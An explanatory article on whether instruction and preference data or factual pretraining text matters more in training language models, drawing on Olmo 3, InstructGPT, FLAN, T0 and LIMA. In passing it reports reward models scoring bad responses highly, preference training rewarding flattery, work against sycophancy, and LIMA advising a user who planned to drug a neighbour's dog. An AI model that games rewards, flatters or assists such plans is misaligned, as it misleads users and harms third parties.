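# Instruction and preference data versus factual text in training language models

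## Two kinds of training data and what each is used for

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training on text sets the network's internal numbers, called weights. Developers use two kinds of text. One is general text, such as Wikipedia, which records what people have written about the world. The other is made up of instructions, example answers and preferences, which show what people want done when they ask for something. Researchers disagree about which kind matters more for how the finished model behaves, partly because they differ over the evidence and partly because they use "matters" in several senses and "factual data" for several different sets of text.

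The same fact can appear in both forms. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, collected Wikipedia articles on events of 2023 and had language models write about five questions per article. The article on the film *Oppenheimer* contains the words "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame". The matching question asks who handled the editing of *Oppenheimer*, and the answer is Jennifer Lame. A model training on the article has to connect "editing" to a film named several sentences earlier, while the question and answer put the film, the job and the person side by side. They also provide an example of a request and a response that satisfies it, which the article does not.

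Preference data would be a third form. A record for this question would contain two candidate answers and a mark for the one a judge preferred. The answers might be the name alone and a long paragraph on film editing that gives the name only at the end.

How a model responds to a question depends on how far its training has gone. A base model, which hasn't been through any of the final tuning stages, continues text in whatever way is likely given the text it trained on. After "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" the likely continuation might be the answer, or it might be four more quiz questions. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes a worse case, in which a base model may answer a multiple-choice question wrongly and then explain why the answer is wrong, because good textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake. This is a plausible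 continuation, so the model hasn't malfunctioned.

A tuned model receives the same question inside a chat template, a set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. In its tuning examples, the text after the second marker was always a successful response, so it answers, though it can still get the name wrong. Maintaining the habit of answering takes few examples. Jiang and colleagues noticed that Llama-2, an open model from Meta, had difficulty keeping to the question-and-answer format after several passes over raw articles, and they dealt with this by mixing in 64 question-answer pairs.

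### The stages of training

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, publishes nearly all of it for its Olmo models, so they are the best examples for studying the whole sequence of training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, both far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

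In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other documents (the larger model stopped at 5.5 trillion). The team kept question-answer pairs and chats out of this stage because they could not gather enough to matter at that scale, and because such data have an "outsized impact on evaluation results", which would have made it harder to compare other sources.

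Mid-training follows, on a selected mixture of 100 billion tokens. Here the team did add task-like material, including synthetic maths problems, questions and answers, worked reasoning and ordinary instruction data. The model then trains on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, about two-thirds of them from the mid-training mixture, to extend the length of input it can handle. The result is the base model, but it has already trained on several billion tokens of instructions, so it is poorly suited to showing what a model can do without instruction data.

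Post-training covers everything after that, and in Olmo 3 it has three steps. Instruction tuning trains the model to reproduce good responses to requests. Preference training then pushes it towards the better of two responses. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and a checker scores them. The checker compares maths results with a known answer and runs tests on code, while another language model scores open-ended chat. The two main versions made this way are Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Tuning for Instruct started from the already tuned Think model because this gave better results.

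Training the 32-billion-weight Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. The stages up to the base model took 47 days, and post-training took nine. Ettinger and colleagues estimated the cost at $2.75 million, based on $2 per processor-hour.

### What each stage optimises

Pretraining minimises the next-token loss. For a document *d* of |*d*| tokens, Jiang and colleagues write it as

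$$L_d = -\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_t \log P(d_t \mid d_{<t})$$

Here $P(d_t \mid d_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, one half adds about 0.69, and one in a thousand adds about 6.9. Every token in the document has the same weight in the average.

Instruction tuning uses the same formula with one change. The model sees the question *q*, but only the tokens of the answer *a* count:

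$$L_a = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

The change affects how much each token contributes to the training loss. If the opening of the *Oppenheimer* article runs to 300 tokens and "Jennifer Lame" takes up three of them, the name supplies three of the 300 terms in the document's loss. The rest come from details such as the release date and cast, and from punctuation. In the question-answer pair, the name accounts for nearly all of the loss.

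Preference data need a different kind of loss, since they contain no single correct text to imitate. The classic method first trains a reward model, a network that gives a response *y* to a prompt *x* a single score $r(x,y)$. It rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The probability that a judge prefers response $y_c$ to response $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

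$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_r = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

When the two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the chosen one is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability rises to about 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. The formula has no term for truth, so training rewards whatever judges reliably prefer, whether that is accuracy, length or flattery.

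Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, then trains the language model to score well. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model it started from, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

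The second term penalizes the new model for drifting from the old one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model only roughly approximates the judges' preferences. It can give high scores to bad responses that are very different from those it was trained on, and without the penalty, training will push the model toward them.

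Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and uses $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training works directly on the recorded pairs and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

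Olmo 3 uses a version of DPO that adjusts for response length. The drift penalty is standard but not always required. The Olmo 3 team left it out of the reinforcement learning stage and reports that this did not destabilise training.

The source of preferences has also changed. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs involve no judge. The team generated the "chosen" response with a large model and the "rejected" one with a much smaller model of the same family, assuming that the large model's response was better. Training the Think version further to imitate the large model's responses made its results worse, but training it on the contrast between the two models' responses improved them.

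### How much of each there is

English Wikipedia has around 7 million articles and over 5 billion words, according to Pew Research Center (2026), enough to keep one reader busy for 38 years. That is very little by the standards of pretraining. These are the amounts Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo 3:

| Data | Tokens | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining mixture | 5.93 trillion | 3.87 billion documents |
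| – Wikipedia and Wikibooks within it | 2.51 billion | 4.24 million documents |
| Mid-training mixture | 100 billion | 236 million documents |
| – instruction data within it | 6.1 billion | about 16 million documents |
| Instruction tuning, Think (7B) | 45.4 billion | 2.27 million prompts |
| Instruction tuning, Instruct (7B) | 3.4 billion | 2.15 million prompts |
| Preference training, Instruct (7B) | not reported | 260,000 pairs |

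The pretraining mixture is more than 2,000 times the size of its Wikipedia portion and about 1,700 times the size of the Instruct tuning set. The preference set is smaller still, at about a quarter of a billion tokens if a pair averages a thousand, which is only a guess.

Wikipedia and the Instruct tuning set are about the same size, and both are small compared with the rest of the training data. In Olmo 3, there is arguably more instruction data than Wikipedia text, because the 6.1 billion tokens of instruction data in mid-training exceed the Wikipedia text even before post-training. The 45 billion tokens for Think are different, since most of them are probably written-out reasoning.

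Other open models have similar proportions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), a paper on the claim that tuning teaches little beyond format and style, lists SmolLM3's training data as 8 trillion tokens for pretraining, 3.2 trillion for mid-training and 37.5 billion for post-training.

Far more instructions are publicly available than any one model uses. In *Large Language Model Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 129 public collections and counted more than 673 million prompts. Some of the best-known collections are tiny by comparison. The databricks-dolly-15k collection has 15,000 prompt-response pairs that people wrote by hand, and Self-Instruct has about 82,600 prompts that a language model generated from a small set of human-written ones. Prompts also differ from books in their wording. Common five-word strings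 include "at the end of the" in books and "write a comprehensive reply to" in a large set of shared ChatGPT conversations.

### How Wikipedia came to be prized

Wikipedia's reputation as good training text dates from a time of smaller corpora, when it was hard to find large amounts of clean, edited prose that covered almost every subject and was free to copy. The standard example is OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a dataset of roughly 500 billion tokens, of which English Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion, or 0.6%. OpenAI gave Wikipedia 3% of the training mixture, five times its share of the dataset. As a result, training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web pages once. OpenAI also included Wikipedia among the examples of good text for the classifier that decided which web pages to keep.

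Five years later, the Olmo team gave Wikipedia no extra weight. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04% of the text available and 0.04% of the text used, and the team left out about a third of their tokens. The good examples for the team's quality classifier came from chat logs, instruction data and a collection of plain-language explanations, so a web page now passes if it resembles a helpful answer. However, the mid-training mixture contains 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions built from Wikipedia passages, more than the raw articles contributed to pretraining.

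### Four meanings of "more valuable"

Calling one kind of data more valuable than another can mean at least four things, and the same data can rank first in one sense and near last in another.

Training data can be judged by gain per token, and small, targeted sets tend to do very well on this measure. Mid-training added less than 2% to the tokens Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model had seen, and the model's average score on a group of maths tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Some of that rise probably comes from the way training winds down at this stage, and the team had picked the data with such tests in mind. It is still a large gain for 100 billion tokens, and a random sample of web text of that size would be unlikely to match it.

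Gain per dollar differs from gain per token because tokens vary widely in price. Volunteers have already written Wikipedia, and copying it is free. A hired expert's answer to a hard question can be expensive, and a model-written answer falls somewhere in between. Training on the data also costs money, and pretraining accounts for over 90% of the compute for Olmo 3.

One can instead measure the importance of data by how much would be lost without it. Removing all the pretraining data would leave hardly any model to tune, while removing only Wikipedia would leave 99.96% of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, including many of the same facts. This measure depends heavily on what other data remains, so a source can score low simply because other websites have copied it so often.

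A developer with no human-written instructions can have a stronger model write some, and Olmo 3's preference pairs show that even preferences have substitutes. But the stronger model had to learn from something, so a substitute that works for one developer may not work for the whole field.

Factual text is only part of pretraining text, but people often treat the two as the same and take evidence that pretraining matters as evidence that encyclopaedias do. Factual text is text written to state what is so, such as Wikipedia. Pretraining text is everything used in the first stage of training. In Olmo 3, 76% of it is ordinary web pages and about 7% is code. Factual text makes up about 14.5% if we generously count every scientific PDF and research paper along with the encyclopaedias. The rest also includes many facts, along with shopping pages, arguments, jokes and people asking each other for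 help. An experiment that compares trillions of pretraining tokens with a few thousand instructions therefore tests the whole mixture and cannot show what the factual part contributed.

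## The view that instruction and preference data matter most

People who think instruction and preference data matter most argue that an encyclopaedia article gives facts about its subject but doesn't show what someone asking about it wants to know, how much they want to read, or which of two correct answers they would prefer. They say that prompts record what people want done and ratings record how well people think it was done, and that adding more articles wouldn't provide this information.

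Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks, so a model can get much better at prediction without getting more useful. In one example, they asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story-writing exercises in French, while a version tuned on instructions and preferences wrote the story. GPT-3 could evidently write French well enough for the task, but it continued the text, as base models do. The team chose its prompts to show this contrast, so the example doesn't measure how often it occurs.

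According to OpenAI's guide for the people judging the results, a helpful response answers the question people meant to ask, even if they asked it wrongly. It doesn't assume that "football" means American football, and it doesn't ramble or repeat the question back. A model that had memorized every Wikipedia article could still fail to meet any of these criteria.

### How OpenAI made InstructGPT

Ouyang's team started from GPT-3 models of three sizes, ranging from 1.3 billion to 175 billion weights. They had few instructions from customers to work with, because GPT-3 followed instructions badly and customers seldom sent it any. The team therefore had contractors write the first prompts. These were tasks the contractors invented, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on the uses people had named when joining the waiting list for OpenAI's service. The team then tuned a first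 model on contractors' answers and put it on the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where customers began typing real instructions into it.

OpenAI notified these customers that it might train on their prompts. It removed near-duplicate prompts, tried to strip out personal details, took at most about 200 prompts from each user, and kept training and test users separate. About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking. OpenAI found them through Upwork and Scale AI and selected them with a screening test.

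| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Rankings are an efficient way to collect preferences. Ranking four responses produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. The 33,207 ranked prompts therefore yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties.

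The written answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. All the answers in the training set together come to roughly 550,000 tokens. The Wikipedia text in GPT-3's dataset was more than 5,000 times as long. (A year later Meta's LIMA team made do with 1,000 examples, and took this as evidence for the opposite view.)

The judges then compared models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when the team added carefully chosen examples to GPT-3's prompt. The paper became famous because they also preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

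Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the models had learned more than the tastes of the 40 people who trained them. The ranking also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the prompts most likely to favour GPT-3.

All this cost very little computing. Ouyang and colleagues give the amounts in petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a day's work by a machine doing a million billion operations per second. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 of them. Tuning the largest model on written answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning run took 60:

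$$\frac{4.9}{3640} \approx 0.13\%, \qquad \frac{60}{3640} \approx 1.6\%$$

Together that is under 2% of pretraining. The figure leaves out the reward model, the experimental runs and the contractors' wages, though the team describes the whole effort as a fraction of what GPT-3 cost. They concluded that spending more on tuning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. If "more valuable" means gain per token or per dollar, this is very strong evidence for the view.

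### What the small model's win does and doesn't compare

The 1.3-billion-weight model had already been pretrained on the same corpus as the larger model. Brown and colleagues trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the larger model had more weights but no more pretraining text. The comparison shows that tuning a pretrained model raised its ratings more than making it 100 times larger did. It doesn't show whether preference data matters more than pretraining text, because both models were trained on that text.

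An experiment that did compare the two kinds of data would have to tune a network with no pretraining, and half a million tokens of answers isn't enough to learn English from. Ouyang and colleagues say the final model's behaviour depends on the underlying model and its training data, as well as on the tuning data and the method.

The choice of yardstick matters too. The team trained the models to please judges and then measured how well they pleased judges. Standard tests give a very different picture, as these scores without worked examples in the prompt show:

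| Test | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B, no pretraining text mixed in | InstructGPT, 175B, pretraining text mixed in | InstructGPT, 1.3B, pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions on a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| DROP (passage questions needing arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |

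The small model that people preferred to GPT-3 is much worse than GPT-3 at all four. It also did slightly worse than an untuned model of its own size on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness with questions that invite common misconceptions, although the larger InstructGPT models clearly improved on GPT-3. The small model had learned to attempt the task, keep to the constraints in the request and sound like an assistant. Customers reasonably value these behaviours, but they are different from knowing more.

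The table also shows what preference training did to the largest model. It lost about 20 points on SQuADv2 and half its score on DROP. To repair the damage, the team added a term to the reinforcement learning objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

This rewards the model for giving high probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining set, so in effect pretraining continues alongside the reinforcement learning. The constant $\gamma$, which they set to 27.8, controls the strength of this reward. For each response the reward model scored, the model also trained on eight extracts of pretraining text, or about two million extracts in total. This doubled the training time. Adding the pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and translation, but little of it on DROP.

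The team also tried strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model instead of adding pretraining text. On the 1.3-billion-weight model, they raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value, and the scores still didn't fully recover. They concluded that the pretraining data were critical to keeping the pretrained model's abilities. The best-known result in favour of preference data thus needed a large amount of general text to keep the model from getting worse at reading. Adding that text made no large difference to the judges' preferences.

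Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that they fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, "mostly our labelers and researchers", working from instructions that OpenAI wrote. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian and three-quarters were under 35. Two judges may well differ on the best way to answer a question about *Oppenheimer*, whereas the identity of the film's editor doesn't depend on who writes the article.

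### Training on many kinds of task

In 2021, some months before InstructGPT, two groups asked whether a model trained on instruction data learns only the tasks in that data or learns to follow instructions more generally. Both groups trained models on some kinds of tasks and tested them on other kinds.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a Google model with 137 billion weights on 62 existing datasets. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten templates for each dataset to turn its entries into instructions. To test the model on entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, they tuned it without entailment or paraphrase data, since the two tasks are so similar. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the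 prompt. FLAN was tuned on at most 246 million tokens of instructions, about 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion tokens in its pretraining set.

Wei's team tested whether FLAN's gains came from the instructions or just from practice on many tasks. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, so that "The dog runs" led to "Le chien court" with no instruction, and another with only the name of the task and dataset in front. Both did much worse than FLAN on new kinds of task, so the wording of the instructions contributed to the gains. The gains were weakest where an instruction adds little. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its untuned version on only three.

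They also measured the effect of the number of tasks by holding out three clusters for testing and adding the other seven to the training set one at a time. The average score rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. Because they always added the clusters with the most datasets first, the experiment can't separate the effect of more variety from the effect of the order in which they added the clusters.

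Later work conflicts with Wei and colleagues' finding that tuning made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new kinds of task. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks had used up the models' capacity. Within a year, however, tuning improved InstructGPT's ratings at 1.3 billion weights, and developers now routinely tune models of 7 billion weights, including the smaller Olmo 3.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets drawn from four kinds of task absent from its tuning data. The group also varied the number of prompt wordings per dataset separately from the number of datasets. More wordings raised the typical score and made the model less sensitive to the phrasing of a request. More datasets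 usually raised the typical score too, but didn't reliably reduce that sensitivity.

Sanh and colleagues also noted that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which is the kind of data one would use to train a model to answer trivia questions. They suspected that such material in the pretraining text largely explains why untuned models can do new tasks. If so, some of the ability credited to pretraining comes from instruction data that was already on the web. The claim about articles holds for Wikipedia but not for the web as a whole, where people often ask each other for things.

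Larger collections followed. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors and trained an 11-billion-weight model on 757 of them. On 119 English tasks left out of its training, the model beat the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT by 9.9 points on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. They found that performance on new tasks depended on both the diversity of training tasks and the size of the model. *The Flan Collection* (2023) then merged the most popular public sets and added new templates. Training on the combined set gave better results than training on the earlier ones, on both familiar and unfamiliar tests and often by wide margins.

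An 11-billion-weight model trained on academic tasks beat InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues had found the reverse. They tuned the largest GPT-3 on the FLAN data and, separately, on the T0 data, using about a million examples each time. Judges preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than a GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' about 13,000 written answers.

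The two results are consistent because each model did best on requests like those it had trained on. Academic datasets consist largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while around 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. Training on more tasks clearly helps, but 13,000 examples of the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers made helped them more than a million examples from academic datasets. Knowing what people ask for is therefore very valuable to anyone building an assistant.

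### Real requests as a resource

FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT are now obsolete, but developers have kept the overall method. Olmo 3's post-training still follows the same broad order, with about 170 times as many prompts for instruction tuning in the Instruct version. Models and automatic checkers now do much of the writing and scoring that contractors used to do. The DataComp-LM and Olmo teams' filters also use instruction data to choose web pages for pretraining.

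OpenAI also still pays people to read its users' prompts and judge the replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and real prompts seen by the news site 404 Media, and reports that the company uses hundreds of contractors for this. A contractor reads a prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several candidate replies. Some of the work aims to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as human. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

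The step where a contractor writes down what the user wants is a small example of this view. OpenAI pays contractors to interpret the request before they judge any answer.

This material is very hard for outsiders to get. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, while the public collection ShareGPT, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, holds around 90,000 conversations that users chose to share. Companies with popular products also have an advantage that grows over time. With InstructGPT, OpenAI had to build a model that followed instructions before customers would send it instructions, and each better model since has brought in more requests to learn from. Wikipedia gives no company this advantage, because every competitor has the same copy.

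Giving contractors access to prompts puts users' privacy at risk. OpenAI hides usernames from the contractors and filters out personal details, but it acknowledged to 404 Media that some sensitive information gets through. According to Cox, some prompts ask ChatGPT to keep their contents private.

### What laboratories pay for

Supporters of the view can also point out that AI companies, which know best what improves their models, now spend heavily on human judgement.

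The work has changed a lot since 2022. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about people whose new job is teaching AI to replace them, follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. She took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Several hundred people on her project spent hours on each task, inventing a question a user might ask a chatbot, writing an ideal answer, and then listing in detail the criteria that made it ideal.

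The lists matter because they let a developer grade answers that no program can check. Automatic tests are a large part of why models improved so quickly at programming, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Another model can grade this work using a professional's criteria, which allows reinforcement learning to work much as it does for code. AI companies have paid billions of dollars in total for such criteria, according to 凤凰网.

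PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, which is at or near the top of the market. The advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting work from $45 an hour. The project stopped after she had worked for two days, and then ended for good.

Mercor's accounts give a firmer idea of the scale. In July 2026 The Information reported, citing a financial document, that the company took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than a year before. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) relayed the details in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of the money, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor has to pay around two-thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work.

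Mercor is one of several suppliers, and estimates for the whole market are much rougher. Investors and industry insiders quoted in *Feeding the machine*, an article on the training-data trade published by December 2025, put the laboratories' spending at over $10 billion a year. About five companies accounted for most of it. The article warns that there are "no good statistics", so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. Demand is spreading, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win business from Chinese developers.

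Some spending is shifting from human ratings to practice environments, which are simulated pieces of software where a model attempts a task, such as filling in a form or fixing a program, and receives a score for the outcome. Anthropic has reportedly considered spending more than $1 billion on them. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments, in July 2026. Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain areas. But someone still has to choose the tasks and define success, so in that sense environments are instruction data with a scoring method in place of the answers.

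### Whether price measures value

A natural reply is that price reflects scarcity. Water is cheaper than diamonds, even though people need it more. Wikipedia is free to copy and every developer already has it, so its price would be near zero even if models depended on it heavily. The price a developer pays for further improvement therefore tells us little about the value of the data it got for free.

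Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, describes a court brief in which Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, accepts that AI companies may train on copied pages. It objects to chatbots that fetch pages while answering a question and don't follow the licence, which requires credit. Companies do pay the foundation for a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, but they are paying for fast, reliable delivery in convenient formats. The articles themselves remain under a free licence, so these payments don't show what the text is worth as training data.

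The scarcity reply is correct but incomplete, because the spending is still some evidence of what developers value. Developers could hire experts to write encyclopaedia articles on poorly covered subjects, but the reporting on Mercor describes them commissioning questions, model answers and marking criteria instead. They seem to think that another hour of a lawyer's time is better spent showing what good legal work looks like than describing the law. They could be wrong, and a race between five rich companies doesn't encourage careful purchasing.

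The argument from spending is also flawed if it counts only payments for data. Developers pay for computing too, and most of that money goes to pretraining, as it did for Olmo 3. The same reasoning would then imply that pretraining matters most.

The $400 an hour that a laboratory pays seems to buy factual knowledge as well as preferences. If a tax lawyer writes criteria for a good answer about selling a house, some will concern tone and length, but others will require the answer to mention a particular exemption, its conditions and the deadline for claiming it. An encyclopaedia might well contain the same facts, but the lawyer's criteria also indicate when they are relevant.

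## The view that pretraining text matters most

Supporters of pretraining agree with the InstructGPT team that a little tuning changes a model's behaviour a great deal, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Half a million tokens of answers can't have taught a model French or storytelling, so it must have learned these in pretraining, and tuning only taught it to use them on request.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this view its standard form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, the paper's term for instruction and preference training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution here is a subset of the kinds of text the model could produce. For example, a base model can continue the rants, recipes,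 forum arguments and patient explanations found on the web, and tuning steers it towards the patient explanations.

The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Critics have used this vagueness in experiments against it, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* restates the hypothesis in terms of algorithmic information theory. Zhou's team tested a simpler consequence, that a small set of examples should be enough if tuning mostly teaches style.

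### A thousand examples

The team fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama-2, on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, and did no preference training. LLaMA had been pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly two million times as many.

Three-quarters of the examples came from websites. The team took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 150 stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, and 200 articles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides. These reference articles became instruction data with very little rewriting. The team used each title as the prompt and the article as the response, and changed the usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer". The team wrote 200 more examples themselves, in the even tone of an AI assistant, and adapted the last 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions.

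Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. For each pair of responses, they chose the better one or called it a tie. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts and preferred GPT-4's on the other 57%. LIMA's response was rated at least as good as Claude's on 46% of prompts, Google Bard's on 58% and DaVinci003's on 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. When GPT-4 was the judge, it chose LIMA's response over its own 19% of the time.

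The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's responses closely. They rated half excellent and found six that failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 45% of responses were excellent and 20% failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that LIMA could do more than reproduce the kinds of answer in its thousand training examples.

Zhou and colleagues tested which features of the examples mattered by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets and having ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

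- For quality, they compared 2,000 Stack Exchange examples that had passed their filters with 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered set scored about half a point higher.
- For diversity, they compared the filtered Stack Exchange set with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Stack Exchange did significantly better, though the two sites differ in other ways too.
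- For quantity, they drew larger and larger sets from filtered Stack Exchange. A 16-fold increase brought no improvement.

LIMA's result on quantity and the FLAN experiments both fit the idea that variety matters more than volume, although they seem to conflict. In the FLAN experiments, adding new kinds of task kept raising the score, whereas the LIMA experiments added more examples of the same kind.

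LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in six of ten test conversations the model lost track of the conversation within three turns. Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and tuned LLaMA again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model how conversation works, so they concluded that it had learned this in pretraining.

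LIMA is weaker evidence about pretraining than its reputation suggests, because nearly all of its comparisons change several things at once. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 were built on different pretrained models from LIMA's. Only Alpaca 65B started from the same LLaMA model. It was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by another language model, and judges tended to prefer LIMA's answers. This is useful evidence that a few careful instruction examples can beat many mediocre ones. Measuring what pretraining contributes would require keeping LIMA's 1,000 examples and varying the pretraining text, which the study did not do.

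LIMA also used no preference training, but thousands of internet users had in effect already judged its training data by voting on posts. The Stack Exchange answers had to be the top-rated ones, with a score of at least 10, and the researchers hand-picked the Reddit stories from among the most upvoted posts.

Only 13 of LIMA's thousand training examples showed the assistant turning down a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. When one user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began to explain how to give it. Zhou and colleagues say that the model is less robust than commercial products, and that such careful examples are hard to write on a larger scale.

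The LIMA and InstructGPT teams both got large gains from well under a million tokens of data. Instruction data therefore gives more gain per token than pretraining text, but a model would lose more without pretraining.

### Assistants without instruction tuning

If pretraining supplies the ability, a base model should be able to act as an assistant without any change to its weights. Lin and colleagues (2023) achieved this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a prompting method called URIAL. The prompt describes how a good assistant behaves, then gives three fixed examples of requests with carefully written answers. The user's request comes last, and the base model continues the pattern. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, two strong open models of the time, scored higher than the versions trained with instruction tuning or RLHF.

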